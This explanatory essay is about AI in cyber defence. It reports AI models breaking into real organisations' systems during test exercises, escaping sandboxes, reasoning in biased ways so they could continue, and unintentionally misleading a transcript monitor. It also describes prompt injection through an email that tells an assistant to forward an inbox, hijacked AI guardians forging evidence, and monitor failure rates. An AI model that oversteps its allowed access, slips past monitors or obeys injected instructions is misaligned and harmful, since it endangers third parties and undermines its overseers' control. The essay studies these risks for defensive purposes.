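| Proving a program correct | The program and its specification | Little, if the specification and proof checker are sound | The checker accepts or rejects the proof |
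| Designing a vaccine | Biological data | Propose a harmful design | Laboratory tests and trials |
| Reviewing employees' commands | Detailed records and the power to block commands | Let an accomplice through or obstruct honest staff | They can review a sample |
| Running the servers that hold model weights | Almost everything on those servers | Copy or delete the weights | Often only afterwards, from the records |

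The claim that defensive AI needs broad access is false for a large part of defence, because an AI can search public code, write proofs and design vaccines without controlling anyone's live systems. The claim is much more plausible for protection against insiders. In Shlegeris's trust displacement, for example, an AI administrator takes over work done by people, so the company has fewer people to worry about but has to worry more about the AI.

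Companies can narrow an AI's access in the same ways as a person's, for example by restricting an AI administrator to a fixed menu of actions. An AI that writes permissions doesn't need to hold them, and one that raises alarms doesn't need to be able to delete records. In a security effort that began in April 2026, Anthropic reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. It also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. Narrow access can slow the response to an attack, because an AI without permission to act has to wait for someone who has it, and some attacks take only hours.

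### The AI tool in the Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, possibly the largest financial theft ever. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) reports that the attackers offered a Binance engineer a fake job interview, after which the engineer downloaded malicious code. On 20 October they used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of the machines of two other engineers, who both worked on the wallets that hold the company's cryptocurrency. Nine days later they used one of those engineers' computers, and credentials stolen from the other, to take the money.

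Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, reports that one of the two wallet engineers had already downloaded tampered software in June, and that Binance noticed and stopped that attack, replacing the computer and changing the credentials. The AI tool helped the attackers reach the same engineer again.

Ori Segal, who runs a security company, told The Jerusalem Post (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*) that the new element in the hack was the victim's AI, not the attackers'. He said every other step used a well-known method that needed no AI model.

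None of the three news reports explains what the tool was for or exactly how the attackers used it. The attackers may have given it instructions from the first engineer's computer, as the engineer would have done. If so, even a perfectly aligned tool might have followed them, because they would have appeared to come from the engineer. Tighter limits on what one employee could do through the tool would have been a more direct remedy. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls.

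The theft is also an argument for AI monitoring. Segal points out that an employee who suspects a job interview was fake has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it would reveal that they were looking for another job. He has no evidence that this happened at Binance, but he suggests that companies promise in advance not to punish such reports. A monitor that detects unusual behaviour on the employee's computer doesn't depend on the employee coming forward. Binance is investing more in AI that detects attacks, so it will also have more AI tools to protect.

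### Prompt injection

An attacker can also take over an AI without having an account on it, by putting instructions in the material it works on. This is called prompt injection. It can work because a language model receives both its instructions and that material as text, and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. For example, if a user asks an AI assistant to summarise the day's email and one message tells it to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, the assistant may do so as if the user had asked.

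Defensive AI is particularly exposed to manipulation because much of its work is reading what attackers have written. To investigate a break-in, for example, it has to read the intruder's files, messages or commands. Aligning a model to help its user offers only partial protection, because the model can still be wrong about what the user wants.

Shlegeris suggests keeping some of this material away from the AI. For instance, an AI investigating odd network traffic may need only the times, quantities and destinations, without any text that the suspicious program was free to choose. But the AI then has less evidence that could clear innocent people. That evidence can include the Slack messages that Anthropic's CLUE reads, some of which an attacker with an employee's account could write.

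### A guardian that works for the attacker

One reader replied to Shlegeris that AI guardians could make a company less secure. The more power a company gives them, the more an attacker gains by taking them over. Spies already value system administrators' accounts for the same reason. The reader gives the example of a phone number added to an account for extra security. A thief who takes over the number can use it to reset the password and lock out the owner.

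The next scenario is a company whose guardians have changed sides. They delete messages that mention the attack, destroy evidence before investigators can reach it, and forge new evidence. When an employee notices something odd, the guardians accuse that employee of leaking secrets and produce a convincing fake email as proof. Guardians that still work properly may also act against an employee who tries to bypass the compromised system, because this looks exactly like an insider attack.

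No published incident resembles this. Such a case would require a company to let the same AI watch staff, alter records and judge who is guilty. A company can separate these powers, keep a copy of its records that the AI cannot change, and have people examine the evidence before they accuse anyone. Xiaohongshu already lets its system cut off employees' access in serious cases before anyone reviews the evidence, which removes part of this protection.

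A defending AI can falsely accuse someone even if nobody has hijacked it. Most of the models in Flynt's simulation suspected the victim without any tampering, so an attacker who wants to frame someone may only need to exploit mistakes the AI already makes.

### What Claude models did in cybersecurity tests

Models have also caused harm without an attacker's help. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had used a zero-day to escape an isolated test environment and had then got into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then searched its own records and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. Anthropic found a fourth in August. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a much wider search, of roughly 481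 million transcripts, found no others as serious.

All four happened during exercises built by the same outside company, in which a model had to find a secret on a target machine. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The models ran without the usual safeguards against hacking, which is standard for such tests.

| Model | What it did | How it described the target |
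|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into a third party's machine and read one person's personal information | Part of the exercise |
| Opus 4.7 | Downloaded a real company's user data and deleted records | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Internal research model | Broke into a third party's system | Simulated, until it realised the target was real and stopped |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed, and used leaked credentials to get into a security company's database | Simulated |

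Anthropic identifies two failings. One is recklessness, meaning that the models kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. The other is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The internal research model spent a long time checking whether it had reached the real internet, and counted 31 per cent of the evidence as a sign that it had. When Anthropic showed a separate copy the same evidence one piece at a time, the copy counted 66 per cent.

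Anthropic also replayed parts of the transcripts with changes. Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 responded better to being told that access was forbidden. It went on to interact with the real company's system in about 69 per cent of unmodified replays, in 23 per cent when the system displayed a notice forbidding access, and in none when the operator's instructions forbade it. The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its exercise impossible and tried to give up eight times, but a fault in the test software kept it from stopping.

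In these four cases, Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence, no coordination between AI agents and no goal beyond the exercise. This matters for defence because monitors are much more likely to catch a model that leaves an honest record of its actions. But four cases cannot establish how models behave when they have a reason to hide something. Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm more readily when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answers. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, and later regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what it said. METR is investigating independently. The UK's AISI reported another incident with Mythos 5 that Anthropic's findings do not cover.

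All of these models had instructions to attack a target, and none was defending one. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, but its own follow-up tests give some reason for doubt because they included ordinary software work. The tasks could be completed only by probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59 per cent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in none. A defending AI could face similar pressure if someone asked it to restore a service quickly and it lacked a permission it needed.

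### What would have stopped them

Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. If so, a conventional security measure would have been enough, however badly aligned the models were. But such measures can fail, as when OpenAI's models found a flaw in an environment that its developers had meant to isolate. Defenders would have had to find that flaw first, which may well require a model of similar ability.

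AI monitors had mixed results when Anthropic tested them on the three incidents it studied in depth. Its newest blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably, though Anthropic had built them after learning of the first incidents. The classifier that reviews Claude's actions in coding products would have stopped two of the three. Another monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would probably have missed the most serious case. It flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the target as simulated. The rate rose to about 50 per cent when Anthropic hid that reasoning from the monitor. Mythos 5 had apparently misled the monitor unintentionally. A monitor also has to be running, and for eleven months Anthropic's biological classifiers had blocked nothing on its contractors' platforms.

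Better alignment training would probably have helped too. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on tasks designed to teach it appropriate limits, such as accepting failure when there was a legitimate obstacle. Anthropic released the other, partly because employees found it much more usable, and now calls leaving out that training a mistake. In a later experiment, Anthropic gave a half-trained version of the model a wider set of such tasks. That version's reasoning scored about 2.8 on average, compared with 4.1 for the released model, on a scale from 1 (least biased) to 10.

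Bad training has the opposite effect. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 on tasks that rewarded cheating, then put it in a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face. This version carried out the attack in 38 per cent of runs, while none of the eight ordinary Claude models tested ever did. All the models faced the same simulated defences, so the difference came from their training.

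In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agree with Anthropic's broader claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. They agree mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They call their review "relatively lightweight" because they based it only on Anthropic's internal report. If they are right, the risk will grow as models improve unless better defence or alignment offsets it.

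### Work that people can check

Some defensive work, most clearly a machine-checked proof, is safe to use even if nobody trusts the AI that did it. In his essay on automating alignment research, Carlsmith divides research by how people judge it. They judge some work by whether it improves a number, and some, like most natural science and mathematics, by well-established tests. For a third kind, which includes philosophy and part of alignment research, they can do little except think about whether an argument is right. Carlsmith is less worried about judging AI's work in cybersecurity than in the third kind.

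The reader who imagined the hijacked guardians takes nearly the opposite view. People can test whether a new model is smarter than the old one, but security is harder to test because it has to hold against every attack, while an ability only has to work in one way. If AI designs a company's whole security system, it may merely fool the staff into thinking they are secure, and an attacker may be the first to discover that they aren't.

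The two views are compatible because they apply to different things. People can check a single patch, proof or vaccine much more easily than they can confirm that a large system has no gaps. Defence therefore depends least on alignment where it consists of separate pieces of work with clear tests.

Omissions are harder to deal with. Suppose an AI finds 100 flaws in a program and reports 99. Maintainers can confirm every report and conclude the AI is completely accurate, but an attacker may need only the hundredth flaw. Carlsmith compares an employee who makes honest mistakes with one who wants the company to fail. The second employee's work needs much stricter review, and some of the damage may come from what the employee chose not to do. Other people's searches reduce this risk because they may find the flaws an AI leaves out, and many of the flaws in Anthropic's ledger duplicated earlier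 reports. A proof gives stronger protection, because an AI cannot prove that a program meets its specification while hiding a flaw that violates it, but so far proofs cover only a small part of the software people use.

Carlsmith thought in 2025 that the models of the time were very unlikely to be deliberately deceiving people to gain power. The incidents of 2026 do not contradict him, since Anthropic found recklessness rather than a hidden plan. But a reckless AI could still seriously damage the servers it administers.

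### Whether defence can buy time

Defence could keep people safe for long enough to make progress on alignment, including with AI's help, so it might not need to replace alignment permanently. Carlsmith's sweet spot, where AI is very useful but cannot yet take over, lasts longer if the world is harder to attack.

His practical concerns are that AI capabilities may advance too fast for safety work to catch up, and that companies may not put enough money, staff and computing power into safety work. The prospect of AI solving the problem could also make people complacent, or give companies an excuse to press ahead with dangerous development. And if people hand over too much of the work to AI, they may understand their own systems less well. His answer to most of these concerns is that people have to make the effort and find the time. Even if AI can do alignment research, he considers it extremely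 important to be able to slow down development.

Others think this plan gets the order wrong. Carlsmith quotes Leahy and co-authors (2024), who argue that people must achieve alignment before they can safely and effectively use AI to work on it. He attributes a still more pessimistic view to the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation known for its warnings about superintelligence. On this view, AI labour will be unhelpful or unsafe without radical progress on alignment, and even human researchers cannot currently make that progress. According to a statement from early 2024, MIRI's Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky want humanity to improve human intelligence first and leave alignment to the smarter people who result. Carlsmith expects this would take a long time and probably require a sustained global pause in AI development.

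The record of defensive AI counts against the broadest form of this view. AI has helped to repair hundreds of flaws, proved properties of widely used software and cut the work of checking wastewater alerts, all without radical progress on alignment. But MIRI's leaders are mainly concerned with whether AI can help people align a superintelligence. Success at repairing software is weak evidence that it can, because people can't yet test a method for controlling a superintelligence on a real one, the way they can test a software repair.

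Carlsmith replies that it would be "extremely foolish" to give up AI labour now, before anyone has seriously tried to use it well. He and MIRI's leaders agree that extra time would be valuable, but disagree about whether AI can do much of the work during that time, and therefore about how long a pause would have to be.

### Chaver's case for security work

Some people would shift effort towards security whether or not it can replace alignment. Abbey Chaver, of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, recommends work on a shortlist of neglected problems, including protecting models from theft and tampering, checking how people use large amounts of computing power, and detecting AI systems that run without authorisation. Chaver estimates that about 120 people have significantly advanced this work, equivalent to perhaps 40 to 60 working full-time. Chaver gives securing critical infrastructure a lower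 priority because an estimated 150 to 200 people already work on it. Chaver calls the investigation behind these figures relatively shallow.

Chaver gives other reasons to work on security. Its problems are well defined, and experts have already developed many of the techniques. Security work also depends less than some alignment research on how a particular kind of AI works, so it should remain useful if developers change their methods. It matters most if AI becomes dangerous before anyone has solved alignment.

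Defence work may not take many people away from alignment either. Chaver thinks the field most needs experienced security engineers, hardware specialists and people who can write technical standards, few of whom would otherwise be working on alignment. When Anthropic strengthened its defences in spring 2026, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, rotated some researchers out of training new models, and paused most new product features. At least in that case, the extra effort came largely from commercial work and capabilities research.

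Chaver also lists objections, and calls them reasonable. A truly superintelligent AI might evade any security measure, in which case only alignment would help. This is a strong reason not to rely on security indefinitely, but it hardly applies to the less capable systems that come first. Security might also be too expensive, or fail because people are easy to persuade, and some other neglected field might deserve the effort more. Better security might also increase other dangers. For example, a state that can no longer steal or sabotage a rival's AI by hacking might consider a pre-emptive strike on its data centres.

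### Security and the concentration of power

The last danger on Chaver's list, which Chaver does not develop, is that strong security could concentrate power. Theft, leaks and imitation all spread AI abilities, including to people who should not have them. If a company or government prevents all three, it may remain the only one with certain abilities for much longer. Monitoring that stops spies can also deter employees from telling outsiders how their leaders use those abilities.

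Alignment does not stop developers from using an AI to seize power, and may make it easier. An AI that reliably does what its developers intend will help them even if they intend to seize power, whereas human staff might refuse. A defending AI would be especially useful to them because it already has information about who has access to what and who has been raising concerns.

Some defences carry much less of this risk than others. Fixing software and cleaning the air benefit almost everyone, while protecting model weights and restricting access to the strongest models mainly strengthen whoever controls those models. Buterin prefers decentralised defences partly because of this difference.

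Outside inspection could limit the risk without exposing the weights, but only if the inspectors are independent. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review of its risk report or remove any part of the review, so the public learned METR's views only because Anthropic allowed it. METR says that Anthropic removed nothing and that no conclusions changed, and it expects different terms in future.
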